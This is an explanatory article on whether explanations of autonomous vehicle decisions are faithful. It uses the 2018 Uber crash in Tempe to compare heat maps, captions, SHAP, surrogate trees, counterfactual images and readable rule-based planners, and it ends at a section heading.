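# Faithful and understandable explanations of autonomous vehicle decisions

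## What is a faithful explanation of a driving decision?

An automated driving system is the sensors and software that do all the driving while engaged, from steering to stopping at traffic lights. Driver assistance, such as cruise control that keeps a set distance, leaves a human responsible for supervising it. When an automated driving system brakes on an empty road, or fails to brake for a person, someone will ask why. The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as any intelligible information that gives a reason, or part of one, for what happened.

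A complete explanation of a driving decision would be unreadable. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) points out that driving software now relies heavily on neural networks, which turn sensor data into outputs through millions of learned parameters. An explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly all of this process and may misdescribe the part it includes.

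A fatal crash in 2018 shows both faults in unusual detail. On the evening of 18 March, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to step in if it failed. The fullest public account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber rewrote much of the software within the year, so the crash is not a guide to how automated vehicles drive today.

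### From sensor data to motion

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides autonomous driving into perception, localisation, planning and control. Perception finds the road surface and the objects on it, using cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Localisation determines the vehicle's position. Planning chooses a route and then a trajectory, the timed path the vehicle is to follow over the next few seconds. Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Planning also depends on prediction, which estimates where each nearby object is about to go.

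Uber's vehicle, a Volvo, carried one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined their data to classify each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (the places where the sensors had already detected it) and a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of driving along that lane. If the predicted path crossed the Volvo's, the planner changed the Volvo's speed or direction.

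Software built in stages that pass results to one another is called modular. Its great advantage for explanation is that the intermediate results have names. An engineer can see in the log that, at a given moment, the system classified an object as a bicycle travelling in the left lane. The log shows which stage went wrong, but not why the classifier chose "bicycle", since the classifier is usually a neural network itself.

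An end-to-end system has no such stages to inspect, because a single network turns images into driving commands, with only numbers in between. Omeiza and colleagues describe one by Kim and colleagues that produces acceleration and course changes from camera images. A separate model, trained on driving videos that people had annotated with explanations, then writes a sentence about what the car did. That sentence may read well without reflecting how the driving network reached its decision. Omeiza and colleagues also worry that most driving datasets contain video of the road but nothing about the vehicle's internal state. A model that learns to explain from them may learn what a sensible driver's reasons would be rather than what caused the car's action.

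A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) is a single network that takes camera images and outputs both a trajectory and a written description of the scene and the intended manoeuvre. This text, the model's stated reasoning, is far easier to read than an engineering log. But the network can produce the text and the trajectory from the same images without either depending on the other, so researchers have to test by experiment whether the text influences the trajectory.

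### Faithful, plausible, interpretable

The standard definitions come from research on software that processes language. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. A faithful explanation of a driving decision correctly describes what produced that decision.

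Usage of "interpretable" is less settled. Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as a synonym of "explainable", as do Atakishiyev and colleagues. Omeiza and colleagues reserve it for techniques transparent enough for their intended audience, mostly developers, and do not expect lay people to understand them quickly. Their usage is helpful because it takes the reader into account. An explanation is interpretable to a reader who can understand it in the time available, so a page that an engineer can understand in a week may not be interpretable to a passenger who has five seconds to read it.

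An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty road because its software misclassified a bridge's shadow as a wall, and a passenger asks why.

- Faithful only: a printout of every number the network computed in the half second before braking.
- Plausible only: a page of radar equations that blames an echo from a lorry. The passenger cannot follow it, but it looks expert, and there was no echo.
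- Interpretable only: "The car braked because it is Tuesday."

A faithful explanation can be less believable than a false one. "The car took a shadow for a wall" is faithful and easy to understand, yet many passengers would sooner believe "the car braked for an animal", which is false. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when there are legal consequences. In their example, a judge sees software's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation shows how the software reached the prediction.

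People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so those who rate its quality are rating its plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust and would perform better, although the highlighting does not describe anything the program did. Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of claims that a model is interpretable by design, which need the same checking as any other claim. This warning applies to a driving VLA that writes out its reasons.

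Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it necessarily loses information and will not match that process for some inputs. They propose grading faithfulness and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, either for a particular model and task or for a particular range of inputs. A method might explain lane changes on a motorway well but reactions to pedestrians at night badly. This approach is sensible for engineering but less helpful after a crash, because a good average is weak evidence that the explanation of one particular decision is faithful. They do allow for grading the explanation of a single decision, which is what an investigator needs.

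Losing information and being wrong are different faults, but a single grade can fail to distinguish them. One way to separate them is to add the missing facts and check whether the original statement is still true. "The car braked because a cyclist swerved" leaves out that the road was wet and that the car therefore braked earlier than usual. The statement is still true when those facts are added, but it would be false if the car had actually braked for a reflective sign behind the cyclist. "Because" implies that the car would not have braked in that way without the swerve, and that can be checked. A third fault, between these two, is a true statement that leads its reader to a false conclusion. "The car detected the cyclist and braked" is accurate even if a disastrous two seconds passed between the detection and the braking, but a reader could conclude that the car braked immediately.

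### The Tempe crash at three lengths

In one sentence: the Volvo did not brake for Herzberg because, until 1.2 seconds before impact, its software did not predict a collision.

That sentence is true but incomplete. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so the sentence covers 4.4 seconds of inaction but not the last 1.2 seconds, when the software had predicted a collision and still did not brake hard. It also leaves out the operator and the reason the prediction came late.

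Press accounts of the same length were worse. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reported that the vehicle did not stop because "it wasn't programed to react to jaywalkers". This has some basis, since the software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. But the NTSB also found that the software could identify pedestrians, and might have predicted a crossing from a person's observed movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object instead. The press explanation is therefore wrong, and it suggests the wrong repair, because a rule about jaywalking pedestrians would not have helped someone the software never recognized as a pedestrian.

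The reporters had some excuse, because even careful investigators can shorten a chain of causes into something misleading. One passage of the NTSB's report attributes the failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. That is hard to reconcile with the report's own description of the design, in which a crosswalk affected the goal the system assigned to a pedestrian, not whether it recognised one. KPBS (2019), the San Diego public broadcaster, was more accurate in writing that the car did not recognise her as a jaywalking pedestrian, but wrongly added that its braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. The system would brake if the braking its design permitted was enough to prevent the collision.

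A paragraph can hold more:

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and kept detecting her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and did not predict her path in time. When it calculated that a collision was coming, avoiding it required harder braking than the design allowed. The design also ruled out emergency braking only to reduce the severity of a crash, and left that braking to the operator. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the Volvo struck Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

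Every statement in the explanation is consistent with the full record, but one is misleading. "Went on detecting her" suggests that the software was building up a picture of a person walking across the road, but the log of its successive classifications shows that it was not.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, at 44 mph |
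| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Treated her as a new object, with no history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | History unavailable again |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the Volvo's left | No conflict predicted |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | History unavailable after each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | History unavailable again |
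| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No conflict predicted |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane | Planned to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Steering round her no longer possible; one-second hold on braking began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Hold ended; alarm sounded; plan for gradual slowing |
| 0.02 | | | Operator took the wheel |

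Each time an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. Once an object had been labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software gave it the goal of travelling along its lane. For over four seconds, the software therefore switched between predicting a stationary object and predicting one moving parallel to the Volvo, while a woman walked across the road. Both shorter accounts leave out this part, which an engineer would need most. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object kept its history when its class changed.

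The last 1.2 seconds before the collision included a one-second delay, called action suppression, that Uber had programmed before any emergency braking. Uber feared that false alarms would make its vehicles brake violently and unnecessarily. The operator got no warning when the delay began. The delay can't be singled out as the fatal flaw, because the software had already calculated that it could not prevent the collision within the design's braking limits. Those limits capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which deceleration could build up at 5 metres per second cubed. Starting from no braking, the Volvo would have needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds just to reach the permitted maximum, longer than the 1.2 seconds it had. Tempe police estimated that the vehicle could have braked about 30 per cent harder than the cap.

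Even the timeline is incomplete. It gives the labels but not the reasons for them, and the NTSB notes that path prediction relied on many more factors than its table lists. Simulations only partly help. In a reconstruction of the crash, Uber's later software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. But Uber had by then changed the tracking, the jaywalking rule and the emergency braking, so the result does not show which change would have been enough.

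An explanation of the crash has to cover more than the software's decision. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond.

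### Who asks, and what each can use

Omeiza and colleagues sort the people who want explanations into three groups: end-users (including passengers, pedestrians and other road users); developers and technicians; and regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. They do not list courts, although Kuznietsov and colleagues mention legal proceedings as one use for explanations.

A passenger can use a one-sentence explanation, but has only a few seconds to take it in and no way to check it. Kuznietsov and colleagues hope that explanations will make passengers' trust match what the vehicle can do. A convincing but false explanation would prevent that. An engineer wants the timeline and the raw data beneath it, even if the data is hard to read, to find the code or training data that needs changing.

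Regulators are less concerned with the Tempe crash itself than with the system's design. They can use a general statement, such as that the software discards an object's history whenever its label changes, with evidence that the statement holds across a whole fleet. An insurer settling a claim needs to know whether the software or a human was in control, what each did, and when. The paragraph-length account would answer much of that, provided the insurer can trace each statement to recorded data.

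A court needs an account that the opposing side can challenge, based on evidence that both sides can examine. Federal law forbids using any part of the NTSB's detailed report in a civil suit for damages over the accident it describes, so a family suing over a crash like this one would have to prove the discarded tracking history and the one-second delay by other means.

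## How are simplified explanations produced?

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk at 40 km/h. A woman stands at the kerb, with a delivery van just beyond her, and the car slows to 15 km/h. Its software may have reacted to the woman, the painted stripes, the van or some combination of them. Researchers have developed several ways to explain such a decision briefly, and the explanations do not always agree.

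*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) distinguishes intrinsic explanations, which come from interpretable driving algorithms, from post-hoc explanations of an already trained model. Engineers can add a post-hoc method without changing how the car drives. But because a separate procedure produces the explanation, someone has to show that it describes what the driving model did.

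### Heat maps

A heat map is a camera image with colours laid over the regions that most affected a network's output. In the crosswalk example, it might show a red patch over the woman and a fainter one over the stripes.

The simplest way to make a heat map is to cover a small patch of the image, run the network again and record how much the output changes, then repeat this for every patch. If covering the woman cuts the planned braking from 3 metres per second squared to 0.5, her patch gets a strong colour. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, Yang and colleagues applied this method to networks that drive from camera images, and Schinagl and colleagues removed lidar points instead of covering pixels. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, avoids the repeated runs. It calculates how sensitive the output is to each of the network's internal features, usually in the last layer, and colours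 the places where the influential features are active. Many driving networks also contain an attention mechanism, which multiplies the features of each image region by a weight. Engineers can draw those weights as a heat map with almost no extra computation.

All of these maps show a location but not why it mattered. A red patch over the woman could come from a network that recognised a pedestrian or from one that reacted to her orange coat. The map does not show how the network combined the woman with the stripes, or whether it would have slowed for either alone.

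Some maps are not even reliable about location. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned parameters of image-recognition networks with random numbers and drew the maps again. This erased everything the networks had learned, so maps that depended on that learning should have changed a great deal. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but those from another method, guided backpropagation, hardly did, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. An engineer who saw a pedestrian's outline in such a map could conclude that the network had detected her even if it had not.

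Zablocki (2025) cites this result in *Explaining vision-based driving models* as a reason to doubt that heat maps are always faithful to a driving model. The toolbox that Schorr and colleagues built for driving networks nonetheless includes guided backpropagation. Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change when the parameters change and still mark the wrong region. Kuznietsov and colleagues are particularly wary of attention weights, which can seem to give a sensible explanation that is incorrect. They add that importance scores in general should not be confused with causes, because one can often alter them without changing the network's output.

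### Captions

A caption for the same scene might read "The car slows down because a pedestrian is waiting to cross." In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) built a captioning system that several later groups have extended. Its training text came from crowd workers, familiar with US driving rules, who watched dashcam videos of human drivers. The 6,984 videos contain over 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 described actions. The workers imagined that they were driving instructors and typed what the driver was doing in one box and why in another.

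None of the observers who wrote the explanations knew the driver's actual reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the "ground truth" in their dataset is therefore often an observer's rationalisation, and that nobody can collect human explanations of what a neural controller was "thinking".

To connect the text to the car, Kim and colleagues used the controller's attention. The controller takes the four latest video frames and turns each region *i* of the picture into a list of numbers, *x*ᵢ. It gives the region a weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes

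*y* = Σ αᵢ*x*ᵢ

The model predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from *y* and what it has retained from earlier frames. A region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to *y*, so the weights narrow down what could have caused the decision.

A second network writes the caption. It always receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course, but Kim and colleagues tried three ways of supplying it with the picture:

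- **Strong alignment:** the caption network receives the controller's own *y*, and so works from the same weighted picture.
- **Weak alignment:** the caption network has its own weights, βᵢ, but training penalises it by an amount proportional to Σ αᵢ log(αᵢ/βᵢ). The penalty is zero when the two sets of weights match.
- **Rationalisation:** the caption network has its own weights and no penalty, so it can justify the slowing with any part of the picture.

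Kim and colleagues call the aligned captions introspective, which is a slight overstatement because alignment only ties a caption to a region, not to the reason for the action. If the controller gives a high weight to a region containing both the woman and the edge of the stripes, an aligned caption can still name the woman when the stripes caused the braking. Kim and colleagues found that alignment generally improved the captions, but they judged improvement by how well the captions matched the human commentary, which is evidence of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

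Later systems link explanations more closely to decisions but do not guarantee that the two match. Xu and colleagues trained one network to predict both the action and its explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that people considered object-based explanations more persuasive than pixel-based ones, but Kuznietsov and colleagues note that decisions and explanations in this system do not necessarily correlate. Driving VLAs raise the same problem.

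Even a faithful caption omits nearly all the quantities. The reader does not learn how far away the woman was, how confidently the software classified her as a person, or what would have happened if she had stepped back.

### Feature scores and surrogate trees

Some methods work with named quantities, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian, instead of pixels. SHAP, the best known, gives each quantity a score for its contribution to a decision. The scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. To score a feature, SHAP adds the features to the model one at a time, records how much the output changes when that feature arrives, and averages the change over every possible order of arrival:

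φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of features, the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when given only the features in *S*. In practice, software fills in the missing features with values from other situations. It also approximates the sum, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature.

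Suppose, as an invented example with two features, that the model brakes at 3 metres per second squared when there is both a pedestrian and a crosswalk, at 1 for a pedestrian alone, and not at all for a crosswalk alone or an empty road. Adding the pedestrian first increases the braking by 1, and adding the pedestrian after the crosswalk increases it by 3, so the pedestrian's score is the average, 2. Adding the crosswalk first changes nothing, and adding it after the pedestrian increases the braking by 2, so its score is 1. The reader sees two bars, with heights of 2 and 1.

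The bars add up to the braking of 3, but they don't show how the model works. A different model that always braked at 2 for a pedestrian and added 1 for a crosswalk would produce identical bars, but it would brake at every empty crosswalk, which this model would not. Filling in missing features can also create impossible scenes, such as a pedestrian 5 metres away on a road with no pedestrians. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that SHAP can give explanations inconsistent with those of other scoring methods, and that relying on it blindly may not make driving safer.

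A surrogate tree replaces the scores with a rule. An engineer records the model's decisions in many situations, then fits a short decision tree that reproduces them as often as possible. For the crosswalk, the relevant branch might be "If a pedestrian is within 20 metres and a crosswalk is ahead, slow down." Cui and colleagues combined the two approaches for a model that follows another vehicle. They used SHAP to choose the important features, then trained a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, to explain the model's decisions from those features alone. Ponn and colleagues used a random forest to predict, from facts about the surroundings, how well a camera-based detector will do. This could help an engineer who suspects that the van made the woman hard to detect.

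The tree leaves out every case in which the model departs from the tree's rule. It can also match the model's decisions for the wrong reason. If nearly all the pedestrians in the engineer's sample were standing at crosswalks, a tree that checks only for crosswalks would fit the data almost as well as one that checks for people. Such trees often leave out time as well. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) criticise a tree-based method by Omeiza and colleagues for ignoring both what led up to a decision and the car's objectives.

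### Intentions inferred from behaviour

Montese and colleagues start from recordings of a vehicle's movements and surroundings, plus a detailed map, without using the driving software. Their data is 830 drives from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. Each drive is about twenty seconds long, with two samples per second.

They first reduce every sample to eleven simple facts, such as whether the speed is low, medium or high, whether a crosswalk is ahead and whether a pedestrian is ahead. They also label the vehicle's action, such as braking or turning left. Each combination of facts becomes a point in a graph. Each arrow between points gives the probability that the vehicle took a given action and moved from one combination to the next.

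The researchers then write a list of "desires" by hand. The one for the crosswalk scene applies when the vehicle is moving near a crosswalk with a pedestrian in front, and braking or stopping fulfils it. The vehicle's "intention" at any point in the graph is the total probability of all the paths from there that end with the desire fulfilled. Montese and colleagues attribute an intention to the vehicle when that probability meets a threshold of 0.5. A reader would see something like "The car intends to let a pedestrian cross (0.8)."

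An "intention" here is a forecast based on what the vehicle did in similar situations, not something inside the software, so the word could mislead a passenger or a judge. Across all the desires on the list, Montese and colleagues could attribute an intention 75.7 per cent of the time, with a 92.0 per cent chance that the vehicle would fulfil it. They could attribute the intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk only 1.0 per cent of the time, because such scenes are rare in the dataset. When they did, the vehicle fulfilled it in 83.6 per cent of cases. They suggest that in the rest it may have steered around people, or disregarded people outside its lane. These cases look the same in the graph, which records only whether a pedestrian is somewhere in front.

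A high success rate in forecasting does not guarantee a sensible explanation of a particular act. In one recorded scene, the vehicle braked after another car cut in without signalling. When Montese and colleagues queried the graph for the purpose of the braking, it returned a lane change to the left, because braking had a 20 per cent chance of raising that intention by 0.008. The list of desires did not include avoiding a collision. The researchers recognise that the braking probably served a purpose of that kind, and they plan to extend the list. Until it is extended, the motive given for the braking is almost certainly false and will mislead readers who trust it. The researchers also traced an oddly late lane-change intention in the same scene to a lane divider missing from the dataset's map.

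### Edited images

A counterfactual image shows a small change to the scene that would have led to a different decision. In the crosswalk example, the reader would see the original photograph, in which the car slows, and an edited copy without the woman, in which it continues.

Changing pixels directly works poorly because alterations too small for a human to notice can flip a network's output. Methods such as STEEX and OCTET, which Zablocki presents, therefore use a second network to generate realistic street scenes. OCTET encodes the original image as a set of objects, adjusts that encoding until the driving network's decision changes, and turns the result back into an image. The user can limit the changes to part of the scene, such as the road or one car. An engineer could ask for an edit that moves only the van and leaves the woman unchanged.

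It is easy to check that the decision changes by giving the driving network both images, but harder to know which difference between them mattered. Zablocki shows one pair in which parked cars appear on both sides of the road, but the buildings are also closer, the sky is duller and the dashboard is brighter. Any of these could have contributed to the new decision. A single pair also leaves out every other edit that would have changed the decision. The car might have kept its speed if the woman had been facing away, or if the stripes had been worn.

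GIFT, a later method by Zablocki and colleagues, tries to isolate the cause of a decision. It collects many counterfactual pairs and uses a vision-language model to list the differences in each. A language model then uses these lists to propose general explanations, such as "dense traffic in the left lane prevents a right turn". Finally, image-editing software adds or removes the proposed factor in other pictures, and the researchers score how often the decision changes, from 0 (no effect) to 100 (a perfect effect). Three of the factors in Zablocki's example scored 51, 45 and 27.

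In that example the researchers knew that the network had a flaw, which made obstacles on either side of the road affect its prediction of whether the car could turn right. None of the 20 people who worked without explanations found the flaw, compared with 13 of the 20 who saw counterfactual images and everyone who saw GIFT's explanations. This is good evidence that GIFT can find a real cause, although the test used a network that classifies single images, not a complete vehicle reacting to a moving scene.

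### Re-running the scene

CEMA, a method by Gyevnar and colleagues, changes events instead of pictures. It starts from a moment shortly before the car slowed and simulates many ways the scene could have continued, using a model of what other road users might do and how the car would respond. The woman walks into the road in some simulations and turns away in others, and the van may pull out or stay where it is.

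CEMA then compares the simulations in which the car slowed with those in which it did not. Suppose the car slows in 57 of the 60 simulations in which the woman crosses, but in only 4 of the 40 in which she turns away. Her movement is then strongly associated with the slowing. If the car slows about equally often whatever the van does, the van gets a low score. CEMA ranks the causes according to a psychological model of how people pick one cause from many, then turns the top of the list into a sentence: "The car slowed because the woman was about to cross."

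The sentence deliberately omits weaker causes, so it would not mention a van that made the car slow slightly earlier. More seriously, the explanation can only be as faithful as the simulation. Montese and colleagues point out that Gyevnar's approach requires knowing the vehicle's design, such as the reward function that scores its possible actions. This is an advantage when the simulator runs the car's real planner, because the simulated reactions are then the car's own. But Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest also using CEMA, with its readable planner, to explain a car whose planner is a neural network. The result would explain why the readable planner slowed down, and someone would still have to show that the neural network slowed for the same reason.

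### Planners that people can read

Alternatively, a car can be built so that its decision procedure is itself the explanation. Several of the planners that Kuznietsov and colleagues review choose among a few named manoeuvres, such as continuing, slowing down or changing lane. Some also infer the goals of other road users by assuming that people move sensibly towards them. For example, a woman who has walked straight to the kerb and turned to face the road is more likely to be crossing than waiting for a lift. The planner simulates each manoeuvre against the likely behaviour of others and picks the best.

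With an estimated 60 per cent chance that the woman will cross, and with invented costs for danger, discomfort and delay, the log of such a decision might look like this:

| Manoeuvre | Cost if she crosses | Cost if she waits | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at 40 km/h | 100 | 0 | 60.0 |
| Slow to 15 km/h | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Stop | 3 | 6 | 4.2 |

The expected cost of slowing is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8, the lowest of the three. An investigator can check the arithmetic, challenge the 60 per cent and calculate what the car would have done with a different estimate. This log is a faithful account of the choice because the car used these numbers to make it. A real search produces many more entries, over several steps into the future, so a passenger would still need someone to summarise the log. Kuznietsov and colleagues found that few of the papers on readable systems produce explanations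 for ordinary users, and that analysing the systems takes considerable expertise.

Rule hierarchies make priorities explicit instead of combining everything into one score. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes "rulebooks", which rank the rules a car should follow. The version by Censi and colleagues ranks ethical rules, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law, and puts local driving customs lower down. If the car cannot obey every rule, it breaks the least important ones. At the crosswalk, the explanation could be that the car broke a low-ranking rule about keeping up with traffic in order to obey a higher one about giving way. Manas and Paschke add explicit exceptions, so that a car may cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle and record why this was allowed.

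Traffic laws must be made precise before software can apply them. Researchers often write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. One variant also measures the margin by which the car met or broke a rule. If a rule requires 5 metres between the car and any pedestrian, and the closest approach was 7 metres, the margin is +2. A closest approach of 4 metres gives −1, a violation. But the law may require only a "sufficient distance". Maierhofer and colleagues, formalising German rules for following another car, drew on court decisions and on the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, for example 20 metres at 40 km/h. The margin in the log therefore depends partly on an interpretation of the law, and a court could disagree with that interpretation.

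Software can also apply such rules from outside the planner. A monitor checks the planned or actual trajectory against them and logs the result. Manas and colleagues give the example of an entry stating that the vehicle went 0.2 metres over a lane boundary to avoid an obstacle, and that this was acceptable in an emergency. Rizaldi and colleagues proved mathematically that their rule checker was correct. However, a log entry can describe the cause of a manoeuvre only if the planner used the rule to choose its path. If a neural network chose the path and the monitor only checked it afterwards, the entry shows that the manoeuvre was lawful but gives no evidence about why the network made it, so "to avoid an obstacle" would be a guess.

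### What stays opaque, and what it costs

All of these readable planners rely on a separate component, usually a neural network, to detect the woman at the kerb. Manas and colleagues identify perception as a critical weakness, since a subtle change to an image can make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A planner given that wrong label would produce a clear log, correct at every step, of why it did not stop. The log would show the wrong label but not its cause, as the Tempe log did.

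Some researchers are also trying to make perception interpretable by having networks identify named concepts, such as colour and shape, before they classify an object. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that the concepts are hard to choose, and that training often requires data in which people have labelled every concept.

There is little evidence on whether making a model explainable worsens its driving. Zablocki warns that models designed to explain themselves "may sacrifice driving accuracy", but gives no figure. Kuznietsov and colleagues, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, say there is arguably no trade-off between performance and transparency, but they give no figure either. They do note that searching through simulated manoeuvres takes a lot of computation, and that hand-written manoeuvres and rules may not extend to more complicated situations. The measurements that Manas and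 colleagues report are for perception, where a traffic-sign network with built-in logical rules did about as well as ordinary networks on normal images and significantly better on images altered to cause errors. This is encouraging, but recognising signs is a small part of driving.

### How well have researchers tested these methods?

Kuznietsov and colleagues surveyed 84 publications found in September 2023 and described the evaluation of heat maps, attention weights and similar methods as "usually cursory". The papers tend to report numbers that are hard to interpret and give little information about where a method fails. Kuznietsov and colleagues do not count how many papers tested faithfulness. They conclude that these methods are not sufficient on their own where regulators or courts require trustworthy explanations, and they call for rigorous testing that concentrates on failures.

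More recent work varies in how well it answers that call. GIFT edits the input image to test directly whether a proposed cause affects the decision. Zablocki rates GIFT and counterfactual images as faithful, and heat maps and self-explaining language models as not faithful, but the methods he rates include his own group's. The reliability scores for policy graphs measure whether a vehicle does what the graph predicts, and a prediction can be correct without identifying the cause.

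Researchers continue to propose uses for explanations that depend on faithfulness. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a network that produces driving decisions with text and visual explanations, and suggests that users could choose a less accurate model if its explanations show more logical reasoning. If the explanations are merely plausible, those users would be giving up accuracy for explanations that may not reflect how the model makes decisions.

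## How much accuracy does simplification cost?

Simplification can reduce accuracy in two ways. A short explanation may describe the car wrongly, and a car designed to be easy to explain may drive worse. The first problem is easier to measure, although the usual measure can make a dangerous omission look negligible.

### Fidelity and the choice of situations

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a simple rule gives the same output as the system it describes. As a probability:

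fidelity = P[*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*

Here *f*(*x*) is what the system does in situation *x*, and *g*(*x*) is what the rule predicts. *D* is a stated set of driving situations and how often each occurs.

In an invented example, a company records 10,000 approaches to pedestrians, 9,800 by day and 200 at night. The car should brake in all of them, and the company summarises its behaviour with the rule "it brakes for pedestrians". The car braked in 9,790 of the daytime approaches and 120 of the night ones, so the rule matches its behaviour 9,910 times, a fidelity of 99.1 per cent. But the car failed to brake in 80 of the night approaches, or two in five, and nobody could guess that from the rule or its score.

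The score is high because only 2 per cent of the recorded approaches happened at night. The same rule's fidelity would fall to about 80 per cent if the car made half its approaches at night, and to 60 per cent if it made them all at night. A fidelity figure therefore means little without a description of *D*.

Adding the right clause can correct the explanation. Suppose the recordings show that 80 of the night approaches were on unlit streets, and the car failed to brake in 76 of those and in 4 of the 120 approaches on lit streets.

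| Statement | Night cases matched (of 200) | Overall fidelity | Night failures left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It brakes for pedestrians" | 120 | 99.1% | 80 |
| "It brakes for pedestrians by day but not at night" | 80 | 98.7% | 0 |
| "It brakes for pedestrians, except on unlit streets at night" | 192 | 99.8% | 4 |

An engineer who chose by fidelity alone would prefer "it brakes for pedestrians" to the blunt warning about night driving, because the warning is wrong about the 120 night approaches in which the car did brake. The clause about unlit streets is better than either because it accounts for 76 of the 80 night failures, though it raises fidelity by only 0.7 percentage points. The engineer should still check it against new recordings, since a condition chosen to fit past failures may not fit future ones.

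Averaging causes part of the problem. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) distinguishes expected error, the average mismatch over *D*, from worst-case error, the largest mismatch anywhere. If every mismatch counts as 1 and every match as 0, "it brakes for pedestrians" has an expected error of 0.009 and a worst-case error of 1. Rao considers the worst case more relevant to safety-critical uses. His definitions also allow mismatches of different sizes, so an engineer could count a missed pedestrian as far worse than braking slightly early.

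A rule with perfect fidelity would match all of the system's decisions, but it could still base them on different factors. Rudin (2018) illustrates this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the tool's scores, found that its model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. A model could therefore reproduce many of the scores from race even if COMPAS never used it. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

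### Local and global explanations

"It brakes for pedestrians" is a global explanation because it is meant to hold across all of *D*. A local explanation covers one decision and the situations close to it, such as "on a dry street in daylight, at about 40 km/h, the car brakes once a pedestrian at the kerb is within 20 metres".

A local explanation only has to be accurate in one neighbourhood. Rao shows that, for a given rule length, the average worst-case error of the best local rules is never greater than that of the best global rule. This is because one could always use the global rule in each neighbourhood, and a different rule may be more accurate there.

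Readers tend to apply a local explanation too widely. A correct account of one daytime stop is no evidence about night driving, and many local explanations do not state how far beyond the original case they apply. Readers can make the opposite mistake with a global explanation by assuming that it holds in every individual case. The explanation "it brakes for pedestrians" can have a fidelity of 99.1 per cent and still be false of a night when the car hit someone without braking.

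### What mathematicians have proved

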